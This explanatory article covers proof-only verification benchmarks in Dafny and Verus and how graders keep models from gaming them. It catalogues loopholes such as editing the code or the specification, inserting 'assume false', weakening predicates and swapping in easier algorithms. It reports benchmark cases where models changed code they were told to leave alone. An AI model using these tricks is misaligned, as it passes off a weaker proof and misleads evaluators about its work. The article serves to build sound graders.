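# Proof-only verification benchmarks: supplying the code, asking for the proof, and checking that the code was not changed

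## Programs, specifications and proof annotations in Dafny and Verus

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a precise statement of what it should do. A proof covers every input, unlike a test, which runs the program only on chosen inputs. Verification takes extra work because, besides the program and the statement, somebody usually has to write down intermediate facts that the computer never executes but that a proof tool needs to accept the program. Researchers now ask language models to write those facts.

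A proof-only verification benchmark measures how well models supply the intermediate facts a proof needs. Its builders take programs with finished proofs, delete those facts, and give the model what remains. The model has to add enough facts for the proof to go through, without changing the program or the statement of what the program should do. A model that could change either one could raise its score by swapping a hard proof for an easy one.

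A verified program contains a specification, which is the formal statement of what the program must do; an implementation, which is the executable code; and proof annotations, which serve only to help the proof tool connect the two. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides programs this way and illustrates the division with a short search method named `Find`.

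### What the verifier does

An automatic program verifier reads the code and the specification and derives proof obligations, which are logical formulas that guarantee the code meets the specification if they all hold. One obligation might be that an array index stays within bounds, another that the returned value has the promised property. The verifier passes the obligations to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true and has built-in rules for types such as integers and arrays. To prove an obligation, the verifier submits its negation. If no values can satisfy the negation, the obligation has no counterexample and therefore holds. The Dafny and Verus verifiers both use a solver named Z3.

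Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Its methods look like ordinary imperative code, with assignments, `if` statements and loops, and the specification is written alongside the code in the same file. According to the official Dafny tutorial, the verifier also proves that a program has no runtime errors, such as an out-of-range array index or a division by zero, and that it terminates, except in loops the programmer has marked as exempt. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) lists compilers from Dafny to C#, Java, JavaScript, Go and C++, so a verified program can run as ordinary software.

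Verus adds verification to Rust, an existing language used for low-level systems code. Specifications and proofs use Rust's syntax with some extra keywords. According to the official Verus guide, a practical reason for choosing Rust is that its type system already settles most questions about which parts of a program can access which memory, so the solver has less to prove.

In both languages, the keyword `requires` introduces a precondition, which must hold when a function is called, and `ensures` introduces a postcondition, which must hold when it returns. The verifier checks each function separately. It assumes the preconditions when checking the body, and at each call it checks the preconditions and then relies only on the postconditions, not the body. The Verus guide gives the example of a function `octuple`, which multiplies an 8-bit integer by eight. It needs the precondition that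 the argument is between −16 and 15, because the product would overflow outside that range. The call `octuple(10)` returns 80, but Verus rejects an assertion that it does until the programmer adds the postcondition that the result is eight times the argument.

A specification can also refer to definitions. *AutoVerus* (2024), a paper on generating Verus proofs automatically, gives an example in which a loop counts the digits of a number. The postcondition requires the result to equal the value of `cnt_dig`, a recursive mathematical function defined elsewhere in the file. That definition is as much a part of the specification as the `ensures` line, because changing it would change what the proof establishes.

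When a proof attempt fails, either the code violates its specification or the code is correct but the solver cannot find the proof. The Dafny tutorial warns that these cases can be hard to tell apart. In a proof-only task, someone has already verified the same code against the same specification, so a failure usually means that the solver needs more help to find the proof.

### Why loops need invariants

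Code without loops has a limited number of paths, so a verifier can turn each one into formulas. A loop may run any number of times depending on the input, so the verifier cannot write out every case. The natural proof is by induction on the number of iterations, but the Verus guide notes that SMT solvers usually cannot do induction automatically.

The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first iteration and after each one. It serves as the induction hypothesis. The verifier uses the invariant as a summary of the loop and discards nearly everything else. When checking the loop body, it may assume the invariant and the loop's test. After the loop, it may assume the invariant and the negation of the test, according to the *Specifications* chapter of Dafny's reference manual.

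An invariant has to meet three conditions, which University of Maryland's *Hoare Logic* (2026), a set of course slides, puts in compact form. Let P be what holds just before the loop, B the loop's test, S its body, Q what must hold afterwards and Inv the invariant:

- true on entry: P ⇒ Inv
- preserved by each iteration: {Inv ∧ B} S {Inv}
- strong enough at exit: (Inv ∧ ¬B) ⇒ Q

The brace notation means that if Inv and B hold before S runs, then Inv holds after it. A weaker invariant is easier to establish on entry but proves less at exit. The *Loops and invariants* chapter of the official Verus guide notes that the invariant `true` is usually too weak and `false` too strong. `true` is trivially preserved but proves almost nothing at exit, while `false` would prove anything at exit but does not hold on entry.

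### The Find example

Here is the method from Ma and colleagues, with line numbers and with the kind of each line on the right.

```
 1  method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)   signature
 2    ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                          specification
 3    ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x                  specification
 4    ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x        specification
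 5  {
 6    i := 0;                                             implementation
 7    while i < a.Length                                  implementation
 8      invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                      proof annotation
 9      invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] != x    proof annotation
10    {
11      if a[i] == x { return; }                          implementation
12      i := i + 1;                                       implementation
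13    }
14  }
```

The method searches the array `a` for the number `x`, starting at position 0 and moving right. If it finds `x`, it returns the current value of `i`. Otherwise it returns the length of the array, which is one past the last valid position. The symbol `:=` assigns a value, `==>` means "implies" and `forall k ::` means "for every k".

Line 2 limits the result to the range from 0 to the length of the array. Line 3 ensures that if the result is a position in the array, `x` is there. Line 4 ensures that `x` occurs nowhere to the left of the result. Together, these lines allow exactly one result for any array and any `x`. Without line 4, a method that always returned `a.Length` would meet the specification, because line 3 applies only when the result is a position in the array. The specification has no `requires` line because the search works on any array. The binary search that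 Faria and colleagues use as their example needs one to state that the array is sorted.

Lines 8 and 9 repeat lines 2 and 4 almost exactly. This is common, and the Dafny tutorial recommends working backwards from the postconditions to find invariants. Each postcondition here describes the value that the method returns, whereas the matching invariant describes `i` at every pass through the loop.

Checking the invariants takes a few steps.

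**On entry**, `i` is 0. Line 8 holds because no array has negative length. Line 9 is vacuously true because no `k` satisfies 0 ≤ k < 0.

To show that the loop preserves both invariants, suppose they hold and the loop's test has succeeded, so `i < a.Length`. If `a[i]` equals `x`, the method returns and there is no next iteration. Otherwise, line 12 raises `i` by one. The new value is at most `a.Length` because the old one was less than `a.Length`. Every position before the new `i` was either already covered by line 9 or just examined by line 11, and none of them holds `x`.

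When the loop exits, its test has failed, so i ≥ a.Length. Line 8 gives i ≤ a.Length, so i = a.Length. Line 2 follows from this. Line 3 holds because its condition, i < a.Length, is false, and line 4 holds because it is the same statement as line 9.

The compact form above assumes that a loop ends only when its test fails, but `Find` can also exit through the `return` on line 11. Dafny checks postconditions at every return point. At line 11, the postcondition on line 2 follows from line 8 and the loop's test, the one on line 3 follows from the comparison that has just succeeded, and the one on line 4 again follows from line 9.

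The verifier also has to prove that reading `a[i]` on line 11 is safe, which follows from line 8 and the loop's test, and that the loop terminates. To prove termination, it needs a quantity that shrinks with each iteration and cannot fall below zero. Here `a.Length - i` works, and Dafny infers measures of this simple form automatically. In harder cases the programmer writes the measure after the keyword `decreases`, and that line is also a proof annotation.

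Small changes can break the proof. With `0 <= i < a.Length` on line 8, the invariant is not preserved, because the last iteration of an unsuccessful search sets `i` to `a.Length`. With `0 <= i <= a.Length + 2`, the invariant holds on entry and every iteration preserves it, but it allows `i` to be as large as `a.Length + 2` at exit, so line 2 no longer follows. The program runs identically in all these versions. The Dafny tutorial makes a similar repair to its own `Find`, which returns −1 when the search fails. Without invariants, Dafny reports that it cannot prove one of the postconditions. With only the counterpart of line 9 added, it reports that the array access inside the new invariant may be out of range. Adding the bounds on the index completes the proof.

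### Other annotations, and what the compiler removes

Some proofs need assertions or lemmas as well as invariants. An assertion, written `assert`, states a fact at one point in the code. The verifier has to prove it and can then use it further on, so a well-chosen assertion breaks a long step into shorter ones. Even facts that look obvious may need to be asserted. The Verus guide builds the sequence 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 in three ways, and Verus fails to prove the results equal until the programmer asserts, with a special operator, that they agree element by element. A lemma is a separately proved statement that the code can invoke. Of the 110 Dafny programs that Faria and colleagues collected, 56% needed assertions or lemmas in addition to contracts and invariants, though many of those were in test code.

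Verus requires some annotations that Dafny does not. By default, it verifies each loop separately from the function around it, so a loop does not inherit the function's preconditions. The Verus guide's example sums the numbers from 1 to n under the precondition that the total fits in 32 bits. The programmer has to repeat that precondition as a loop invariant, even though it may look redundant to a reader.

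Ghost code is code that the verifier reads and the compiler erases from the executable program, so it adds no run-time overhead.

In `Find`, compilation erases the specification on lines 2 to 4 as well as the proof annotations on lines 8 and 9, because both are ghost code. An erased line is therefore not necessarily a proof annotation that a model may rewrite. The specification and the proof annotations are clearly separated in `Find`, but this is not always so in programs with ghost variables and added lemmas.

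### One program, two tasks

In a proof-only task the code and the specification are fixed and the model supplies only proof annotations. Ma and colleagues call this "annotation repair". For `Find`, the model receives the listing above without lines 8 and 9. Everything else stays in place, and the loop has a gap where the invariants stood:

```
 7    while i < a.Length
      // gap: the model adds invariants here
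10    {
11      if a[i] == x { return; }
12      i := i + 1;
13    }
```

The method with the two invariants deleted is the base program, and the deleted invariants are its reference proof. The model can supply any annotations that let the verifier prove the unchanged program, including a longer list or a differently worded invariant.

In an end-to-end task, the model writes both the implementation and its proof against a given specification. Ma and colleagues call this "code generation". The model receives only lines 1 to 4 (the signature and the three postconditions), with a placeholder comment, `TODO: implement`, between the braces in place of the body.

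Now only the postconditions describe what the method should do, and the model can choose the algorithm. It could start with `i` at `a.Length`, scan from the right-hand end, and set `i` to the index of each match. The result would satisfy the same three postconditions, but line 9 could not serve as an invariant for that loop, because it is false at the start whenever `x` is in the array. A model that writes its own code can pick a loop whose invariants it is able to state, whereas in the proof-only task it has to find invariants for a loop that somebody else wrote.

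## What a proof about fixed code establishes, and why the code must stay fixed

In a proof-only task, the verifier derives its proof obligations from the program that the model returns, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes for Dafny, and not from the base program. So if the model changed a line of code, the obligations apply to the changed line.

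A verifier is sound if it accepts only programs that meet their specifications, given whatever the programs tell it to assume. Let C and S be the implementation and specification of the base program. Let C′ and S′ be those of the candidate, the program the model returns, and let U′ be the candidate's unproved assumptions. When a sound verifier accepts the candidate, this follows:

if U′ is true, then C′ meets S′.

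The task, however, was to prove that C meets S. The verifier cannot check whether the statement that was proved matches this one, because it never received C or S.

A candidate with changed code distorts the score, because the model gets credit for a proof it did not find. It does not mislead anyone about the base program, since the reference proof has already established that C meets S.

### The acceptance rule

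A grader for a proof-only task should accept a candidate only if four conditions hold:

1. The verifier accepts the candidate.
2. The candidate's implementation equals the base program's, so C′ = C.
3. The candidate's specification equals the base program's, so S′ = S. This includes the definitions that the specification refers to.
4. The candidate contains no unproved assumption that the base program lacked.

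Together these turn the statement above into "if the base program's own assumptions are true, then C meets S", which is what the reference proof established. The rule allows assumptions already in the base program because human authors wrote a few into some verified programs. Ma and colleagues allow them too. The model may otherwise write any proof annotations that work.

Some published success criteria do not require the code to stay unchanged. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 782 Dafny programs, counts an attempt as a success if the program verifies, keeps every `requires` and `ensures` statement, and avoids `assume false` and `{:verify false}`, two constructs that switch off proof. None of these criteria covers the executable code, although the prompt forbids the model from modifying the given lines. The audit that Ma and colleagues describe checks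 the specification and looks for unproved assumptions. Those checks are enough for code generation, where the model writes the implementation, but annotation repair also requires comparing the submitted implementation with the original.

### A binary search with a gap in its specification

Loughridge and colleagues print a verified binary search as an example of a successful answer. Here it is with comments added and a few lines rearranged, which changes neither its results nor its specification:

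```
predicate sorted(a: array<int>)
  reads a
{
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < a.Length ==> a[i] <= a[j]  // ascending order
}

method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
  requires sorted(a)                                // precondition
  ensures 0 <= index < a.Length ==> a[index] == x   // a valid position holds x
  ensures index == -1 ==>                           // -1 means that x is absent
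    forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x
{
  var low, high := 0, a.Length - 1;                 // the whole array
  while low <= high
    invariant 0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length      // window stays in the array
    invariant x !in a[..low]                        // nothing to the left
    invariant x !in a[high + 1..]                   // nothing to the right
  {
    var mid := (high + low) / 2;                    // middle of the window
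    if a[mid] == x { return mid; }
    if a[mid] < x { low := mid + 1; } else { high := mid - 1; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

The method keeps a window of positions, from `low` to `high`, where `x` might still be. It looks at the middle element and discards the half that cannot contain `x`. In the invariants, `a[..low]` means the elements before position `low`, and `a[high + 1..]` means those after position `high`. Together, the invariants mean that the window stays within the array and that `x` does not appear outside the window.

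Without the invariants, Dafny reports two errors: it cannot prove that `a[mid]` is within the array, or that the postcondition holds when the result is −1. The bounds on `low` and `high` resolve the first error. Resolving the second requires showing that `x` is not in any part of the array the method discards. When `a[mid]` is less than `x`, the method discards every position up to `mid`, most of which it has never examined. This is valid only because the array is sorted, so no earlier element exceeds `a[mid]`. A similar argument applies when `a[mid]` is greater than `x`. When the loop ends, `low` equals `high + 1`, so the two discarded parts make up the whole array and `x` is not in it.

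This program shows what each condition of the acceptance rule prevents. If a grader did not run the verifier, a model could return the base program unchanged and have it accepted, because it already has the right implementation and specification and adds no assumptions.

Failing to check for added assumptions is just as damaging. Loughridge and colleagues show a version of a program that has no invariants and whose first statement is `assume false`. Dafny reports "3 verified, 0 errors", the same message as for the real proof. Anything follows from a false statement, so every proof obligation after that line holds automatically.

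A model could also edit the specification. Deleting the postcondition for −1 would remove one of the two errors, though the array access would still need an invariant. Changing the body of `sorted` to `false` would remove both, because the verifier would then assume a precondition that no array can satisfy. This change would leave every `requires` and `ensures` line as it was, so the success criteria of Loughridge and colleagues, as worded, would not rule it out. The rule therefore has to cover definitions as well as clauses.

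### What else meets the same specification

If a grader checked for changes everywhere except the implementation, the model could replace the binary search with another method body. This follows from the printed specification, but Loughridge and colleagues do not report it.

The two postconditions restrict only some results. If the result is a position in the array, `x` must be there. If the result is −1, `x` must be absent. Neither postcondition restricts a result below −1 or a result of `a.Length` or more. This body therefore meets the specification for every array and every `x`:

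```
{
  return -2;
}
```

The conditions `0 <= -2` and `-2 == -1` are both false, so both postconditions hold vacuously. The proof needs no invariant and doesn't use the fact that the array is sorted, yet the method never finds anything. `Find` can't return an out-of-range value like this because its first postcondition limits the result to a fixed range. Adding `ensures -1 <= index < a.Length` to `BinarySearch` would rule out `-2` here.

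Closing the gap would not preserve the proof problem, however, because a linear search meets the original postconditions and the added one. Renaming `i` to `index` in the body of `Find` and adding `return -1;` at the end produces such a search, and the same two invariants are enough to prove it. The search examines every element it rules out, so the proof doesn't have to reason about skipped positions.

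| Body | Meets the printed postconditions | Meets the added bound on `index` | What the invariants must state | Proof uses `sorted(a)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | yes | yes | bounds on the window, and no `x` on either side of it | yes |
| Linear search | yes | yes | bounds on `index`, and no `x` to its left | no |
| `return -2;` | yes | no | nothing, as there is no loop | no |

A stronger specification can rule out useless programs such as the one that returns −2, but a specification that constrains only results cannot distinguish between two correct algorithms.

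How much a model gains by replacing the algorithm depends on the program. Loughridge and colleagues also print a method from an earlier benchmark, `Triple`, with the postcondition `r == 3*x` and the body `r := x*3`. A model would gain nothing by rewriting that body, since the original needs no annotations. The gain is largest when the algorithm is much more complicated than its postcondition.

### Easier algorithms in practice

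*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) provides evidence that models make such replacements when the rules allow them. The benchmark has 43 software repositories in Lean 4, where programmers write proofs in much more detail than in Dafny. In one version of each repository, the model proves facts about reference code that it cannot change. In the other, which has the same specifications, the model also writes the code, so it may replace an algorithm.

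The clearest case is the `munkres` repository, which solves the assignment problem, such as matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code implements the Hungarian algorithm in 409 lines and moves between six states. Proving that its answer is optimal requires an invariant that connects the internal state to optimality at every step. Three model configurations, GPT-5.5 at two effort settings and Claude Opus 4.8, instead wrote a 164-line program that lists every possible assignment and keeps one with the lowest total cost. Its proof is a simple induction over the list, because the specification also compares the answer with every possible assignment.

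With their own code, all three configurations proved all 19 specifications. With the reference code, each proved 12, all except the seven about optimality and bounds on the total cost. But the replacement code is useless for large inputs because it compares every possible assignment. Ten workers and ten jobs give 3,628,800 assignments, and twenty of each give more than 10¹⁸.

Ye and colleagues identified five such replacements, counting each pair of a repository and a model configuration separately. Across the five, the models proved all 250 specifications with their own code and 201 with the reference code. The first figure is perfect partly because the search covered only runs in which the models had proved everything with their own code. The difference of 49 comes from two repositories, 21 from `munkres` and 28 from `linked_list`, where Claude Sonnet 5 replaced a hand-written merge with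 a standard library routine whose properties Lean's library already proves. In the fifth pair, on `sequences`, GPT-5.5 proved all 84 specifications with either version of the code.

The `sortedcontainers` repository, which is not among those five, closely resembles the `BinarySearch` example. Its reference code finds positions by binary search, but GPT-5.5 at its higher effort setting wrote a linear scan instead. It proved all 49 specifications for its own code and 24 for the reference code. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the invariant that ties the search window to the sorted order, the same kind of fact that `BinarySearch` needs. But GPT-5.5 did not attempt the other 25 specifications for the reference code, so it might have been able to prove them. Claude Opus 4.8 did better with the reference code, proving 40 specifications for it and 33 for its own code.

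The same problem arises in *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms in which the model writes both code and proof. Bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same sorting specification, so a verified answer may not contain the algorithm that the task named. *AlgoVeri* therefore uses a language model to judge each verified program. The judge is meant to reject, for example, a Union-Find structure, which tracks which items belong to the same group, if it lacks the path compression that speeds up later lookups. With this filter, the number of tasks Gemini-3 Flash solves in Dafny falls from 43 (55.8%) to 31 (40.3%). The 12 rejected programs may not all have simplified the algorithm, because the filter also removes programs that bypass the proof.

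### Why a user might accept the changed program

One reasonable objection to fixing the code is that people usually write a specification to record what they need from a program. If it records everything they need, any program that meets it should be acceptable, and a model that finds one with an easy proof has done good engineering. Ye and colleagues take roughly this view of the replacements in their benchmark, which they call behaviourally correct and less efficient. Somebody who only assigns five workers to five jobs, for example, loses nothing by enumerating all 120 possible assignments.

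The objection is strongest when the specification is complete, but few specifications are. The specification of `BinarySearch` allows a method that never finds anything. Even the specifications in `sortedcontainers`, which constrain what the containers return, omit running time, the main reason to use binary search. Ye and colleagues note that specifying running time formally would require a cost model, which their source repositories do not provide. When specifications omit such properties, the original code is often the only record of them.

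Fixing the code is a choice about what to measure. A proof-only task measures what *AxDafny* (2026) calls proof synthesis, as opposed to program synthesis. This works only if every model has the same proof obligations. If one model proves the binary search and another swaps in a linear scan, equal scores would not reflect the large difference in what they proved. Someone whose code is already in use also needs a proof of that code, not of a substitute. For new software, the case for fixing the code is less clear, and Ma and colleagues describe code generation as the setting they ultimately care about.

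Models sometimes change code they were told to leave alone. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) shows a model altering a variable's initial value and introduces a checker that rejects such answers. Requiring identical code also rejects harmless edits. In `BinarySearch`, for example, a model might replace `(high + low) / 2` with `low + (high - low) / 2`. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so the two expressions always give the same value here. To accept such edits safely, a grader would have to prove the two programs equivalent, and no algorithm can do that for every pair of programs.

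## Ghost code, helper lemmas and added preconditions

Programs longer than `Find` and `BinarySearch` often contain ghost variables, lemmas, predicates and clauses about memory. An edit to one of these can change the task, depending on whether it changes the compiled program, changes the theorem the verifier proves, or makes the verifier assume something without proof.

In a proof-only task, the model must be free to write some constructs that the official documentation classifies as specifications. The Dafny manual lists loop invariants and termination measures among its "specification clauses", and the Verus guide counts assertions as specifications too.

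### How ghost code stays out of the compiled program

The compiler can safely erase ghost code only if the executable code does not depend on it. This property is called non-interference, and Filliâtre, Gondelman and Paskevich define it in *The Spirit of Ghost Code* as the ability to erase ghost code without any observable difference in the program's outcome. Ghost data therefore cannot take part in ordinary computations, and ghost code cannot change ordinary data or run forever.

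The ban on ghost code that runs forever is the least obvious of these rules. Suppose a model could insert the ghost loop `while true { }` just before a method returns. After a loop, the verifier assumes that the loop's test is false. Here the test is `true`, so the verifier assumes a contradiction, from which every postcondition follows. The compiler would then erase the loop, and the method would return without any proof that its result meets the postconditions.

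Dafny enforces non-interference by working out which statements are ghost once it knows the types. According to the Dafny manual, assertions and calls to lemmas are always ghost. An assignment is ghost if every variable it updates is ghost. An `if` or `while` statement with a ghost condition is ghost along with its whole body. The manual gives this example, in which `f` is a ghost function:

```
var x := 1;
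if f(x) { x := 2; }
```

The condition makes the entire `if` statement ghost. The assignment inside it would then update an ordinary variable from ghost code, so Dafny reports an error.

Dafny infers which code is ghost, so ghost code does not always carry the keyword `ghost`. For example, `var k := f(x);` declares a ghost variable if `f` is a ghost function. A declaration elsewhere in the file can therefore affect whether the compiler keeps a line.

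Verus relies more on explicit labels. According to Verus' *Specification code, proof code, executable code*, every function has one of three modes: `spec` functions describe properties, `proof` functions prove them, and `exec` functions run. Variables in executable code are executable by default, and Verus' *Variable modes* states that only executable variables exist in the compiled program.

Ghost code in Verus can do things that no running program could, such as copy a value whose type forbids copying or create a value of any type from nothing. It can also reason about division by zero. Verus' *Ghost code vs. exec code* shows that `assert(x / 0 == x / 0)` succeeds, while `let y = x / 0;` fails in executable code. Using a ghost value in executable code is a compile-time error. The research paper *Verus* supports this design with a formal model of the modes, including proofs of type safety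 and of the termination of specifications and proofs.

These checks compare the ghost code with the executable code that the model returned, so they cannot detect whether the model altered the executable code first. They also allow a model to mark an existing variable as `ghost` if no executable statement uses its value. The compiled program then omits that variable. A model may add new ghost variables, but turning an ordinary variable into a ghost variable changes the implementation.

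### Additions that the verifier checks

An assertion is harmless because the verifier has to prove it before using it. The compiler ignores it, according to the *Statements* chapter of Dafny's reference manual. When an assertion fails, Dafny still assumes it for the rest of the method, so later assertions may pass because of a false one. But Dafny also reports the failure, and the program as a whole does not verify.

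Proof blocks group several steps. In Dafny, `assert P by { ... }` contains the assertions and lemma calls that establish `P`, and the verifier discards them once it has proved `P`. Verus has `proof { ... }` blocks for the same purpose. The verifier checks everything inside either kind of block, and the compiler erases it.

A wrong loop invariant only hurts the model that wrote it. Banerjee and colleagues print an example from a method named `onlineMax`, which takes an array `a` and a number `x`. The method looks for the first element after the first `x` that is larger than all of those, and returns its position `p`, or the last position in the array if there is none. A model added this invariant to the search loop:

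```
invariant i == a.Length ==> p == a.Length - 1
```

The variable `p` stays at 0 throughout an unsuccessful search, and the code sets it to the last position only after the loop. The invariant is therefore false when `i` reaches the end of the array, so Dafny cannot prove that the loop preserves it. With that invariant deleted, the model's other invariants are enough to verify the method.

New ghost variables are also safe. A model could count the passes through the loop of `BinarySearch` with one line before the loop and one inside it:

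```
ghost var steps := 0;
steps := steps + 1;
```

An invariant could then relate `steps` to the size of the window. Executable statements may not read `steps`, so the compiled search is the same with or without it.

Dafny also has attributes that guide the solver. `{:fuel}` sets how many times the verifier may unfold a recursive definition, and `{:trigger}` controls when it applies a quantified formula to a particular value. If a model adds `{:trigger}` to a quantifier in an existing postcondition, the text of the specification changes but its meaning does not, so a strict text comparison would reject a harmless edit. Allowing all attributes would be worse, because `{:verify false}` is also an attribute and switches verification off.

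### Preconditions on lemmas and on the given method

A helper lemma has its own preconditions, postconditions and proof. In this example, the first line declares a lemma and the second calls it inside the loop of `BinarySearch`:

```
lemma MidInWindow(lo: int, hi: int) requires lo <= hi ensures lo <= (lo + hi) / 2 <= hi { }
MidInWindow(low, high);
```

The lemma proves that the midpoint of a window lies inside the window. Its body is empty because the solver can do the arithmetic without help. At the call, Dafny must first prove the precondition `low <= high`, which is the loop's test. It can then use the lemma's conclusion to show that `a[mid]` is within the array. Dafny would reject the same call after the loop, where `low` is greater than `high`.

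A lemma with precondition P and postcondition Q proves P ⇒ Q. The verifier must prove P at each call before it can assume Q, so the proof never relies on an unproved claim. Adding preconditions can make a lemma easier to prove, but it makes the lemma harder to use. A lemma with `requires false` can have any conclusion, but the model can call it only where the verifier can already prove `false`, which means in code that never runs.

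A lemma may also call itself, which is how both languages express proof by induction. The verifier must then check that the recursion ends. Otherwise a model could write this:

```
lemma Anything() ensures false
{ Anything(); }
```

A lemma could call itself to obtain the conclusion it is supposed to prove, but Dafny rejects the recursion when nothing gets smaller from one call to the next. A lemma with no body has no proof to check, so it is an unproved assumption.

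An added precondition on the given method has a very different effect. Suppose a model changes the header of `BinarySearch` as follows, adding the condition on the length:

```
method BinarySearch(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (index: int)
  requires sorted(a) && a.Length == 0
```

With an added precondition that the array is empty, `low` starts at 0 and `high` at −1. The trivial invariant `high < low`, which replaces the original three, holds on entry and contradicts the loop's test, so the verifier can treat the loop body as unreachable. The method returns −1, which is correct because an empty array contains nothing. The compiled program has not changed and the proof makes no improper assumptions, but the theorem now covers only empty arrays.

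The verifier checks preconditions at every call, whether they belong to a new lemma or to the given method. A new lemma exists only for the proof, so every call that matters is in the file. But the given method may have no callers in the file, in which case the verifier never checks an added precondition.

If a given method is called by another method in the same file, any precondition added to it must hold at each existing call, so the theorem about the calling method is unaffected. The theorem about the called method still becomes weaker, and that theorem is part of the task if the benchmark fixes every contract in the file.

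### New postconditions and changed definitions

Adding a postcondition to a called method makes the theorem stronger, because the verifier must also prove that the method's body meets it. Code that meets the stronger specification also meets the original, so the condition S′ = S in the acceptance rule is stricter than logic requires. Enforcing it still leaves the task solvable, because the reference proof succeeded with the original contracts.

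This reasoning fails if the called method has no body, as with a method written in another language. Callers still rely on its postconditions, but according to the Dafny manual the verifier has no implementation to check them against. Any postcondition the model adds to such a method is an unproved assumption.

Predicates need more care, as the edit to the body of `sorted` showed. That predicate was in a precondition, but a model could exploit one in a postcondition too. The second postcondition of `BinarySearch`, for instance, could equally well use a named predicate:

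```
predicate Absent(a: array<int>, x: int) reads a { forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> a[i] != x }
ensures index == -1 ==> Absent(a, x)
```

If a model replaced the body of `Absent` with `true`, the postcondition would look the same but hold for any result. A theorem becomes weaker when a predicate in its postcondition is made easier to satisfy, or when one in its precondition is made harder to satisfy. Many Dafny classes have a predicate named `Valid` that their methods both require and ensure, so loosening it weakens what the methods guarantee and tightening it excludes inputs. If the predicate is not ghost, executable code may also call it, in which case the edit changes the compiled program too.

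A model can have a legitimate reason to use a different definition. If `sorted` compares only neighbouring elements, for example, proving a binary search correct requires an induction to show that elements far apart are also in order. The model can leave `sorted` alone, define a second predicate that compares all pairs of elements, and prove a lemma that the first implies the second. Because the specification doesn't refer to the new predicate, the way the model defines it cannot affect the theorem.

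### Clauses about memory

A `modifies` clause lists the memory that a piece of code may change. Its effect depends on whether it belongs to a loop or a method.

The Dafny manual has a method that may modify two objects, `c` and `d`. It sets `c.data` to 100 and then runs a loop that changes only `d`. Without further help, Dafny cannot prove that `c.data` is still 100 afterwards, because it allows the loop to change anything that the method may change. Adding a clause to the loop solves this:

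```
while i < 100
  modifies d
```

Dafny checks that the loop stays within the clause, so this is an ordinary proof annotation. The invariant `c.data == 100` would work just as well.

A method's `modifies` clause is part of its contract. Suppose a model added `modifies a` to the header of `BinarySearch`. The code would still leave the array unchanged, but the verifier could no longer assume this when checking a caller. After one search, it could not prove that the array was still sorted, so it could not prove the precondition of a second search. A broader clause might help a model when a program changes many linked objects, because it can be hard to prove that each one belongs to the permitted set.

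A `reads` clause lists the memory a function's value may depend on. Replacing `reads a` with `reads *` on `sorted` would not change which arrays count as sorted, and the broad form is sound according to the Dafny manual. But the verifier could then no longer assume that `sorted(a)` still held after a write to an unrelated array. The clause on an existing function should stay as it is, while new predicates need their own `reads` clauses.

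### Giving up termination

A `decreases` clause with a measure is a proof annotation, even though it may appear in a method's header beside the preconditions and postconditions. In an example from the Dafny manual, the method `A(x)` calls `B(x)`, which calls `A(x-1)`. The clauses `decreases x, 1` on `A` and `decreases x, 0` on `B` let Dafny prove that the calls end, because each call either lowers the first number or keeps it the same and lowers the second. Neither clause affects what the methods return.

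With an asterisk in place of the measure, the clause has the opposite effect:

```
while low <= high
  decreases *
```

Dafny now skips the termination proof for this loop, so it no longer checks that the method finishes, only that the result is correct if it does. This weaker property is called partial correctness, and a loop that never ends satisfies it for every postcondition.

Dafny requires any method containing a loop marked `decreases *` to carry the same clause in its header, so the asterisk is also visible outside the body. Dafny does not allow it on functions, lemmas or other ghost methods. If the code is unchanged and the original proof covered termination, the loop does end, but the model has not proved it. A base program that already has the asterisk, such as a server meant to run indefinitely, can keep it.

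### Ghost outputs

Most ghost code in a given program only supports the proof, but in `onlineMax` some of it determines whether the postconditions hold. Banerjee and colleagues print a header that includes these lines:

```
method onlineMax(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (ghost m: int, p: int)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < x ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < x && a[i] == m
```

The ghost output `m` is the largest of the first `x` elements. The compiled method returns only `p`, but the body must still assign `m` for the proof. The printed listing abbreviates the part of the body that would do this. An assignment such as `m := best;` would be enough, where the ordinary variable `best` holds the largest element so far. The compiler erases this assignment, but without it `m` could be any integer and the verifier could not prove either postcondition.

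Viper's *Ghost code* page on Gobra, a verifier for Go, has a similar example. A function that finds the largest element of an array returns that element's position as a ghost output, so the contract can refer to the position directly instead of stating only that a suitable position exists.

In `onlineMax`, a model could safely rewrite the assignment to `m`, because the two postconditions allow exactly one value. Under a looser contract, a rewrite could change that value and still verify. The method's last postcondition is evidently meant to require that `p` is the last position when no later element exceeds `m`. As printed, its premise is `forall i :: x <= i < a.Length && a[i] <= m`. This requires every integer `i` to be a position in the array, so the premise is always false and the postcondition has no effect. Replacing `&&` with `==>` would fix it.

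Suppose somebody made that repair but dropped the two postconditions that determine `m`. A model could then write:

```
m := a[x] - 1;
```

The element `a[x]` would now exceed `m`, so the premise would be false again and the postcondition would not restrict `p`. The executable code and the contract would be unchanged. The loose contract of `BinarySearch` similarly allowed a result of −2. An existing assignment to a ghost output works like a definition that the specification uses, so the safest course is to keep it fixed.

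### Run-time checks that look like assertions

Dafny's `assert` and `expect` statements look alike but behave differently:

```
assert x !in a[..low];
expect x !in a[..low];
```

Dafny's verifier must prove the condition in an `assert` statement, which the compiler ignores. The verifier assumes the condition in an `expect` statement, and the compiler inserts a check that halts the program if the condition is false. The Dafny manual warns that an `assert` succeeds automatically if it follows an `expect` with the same condition.

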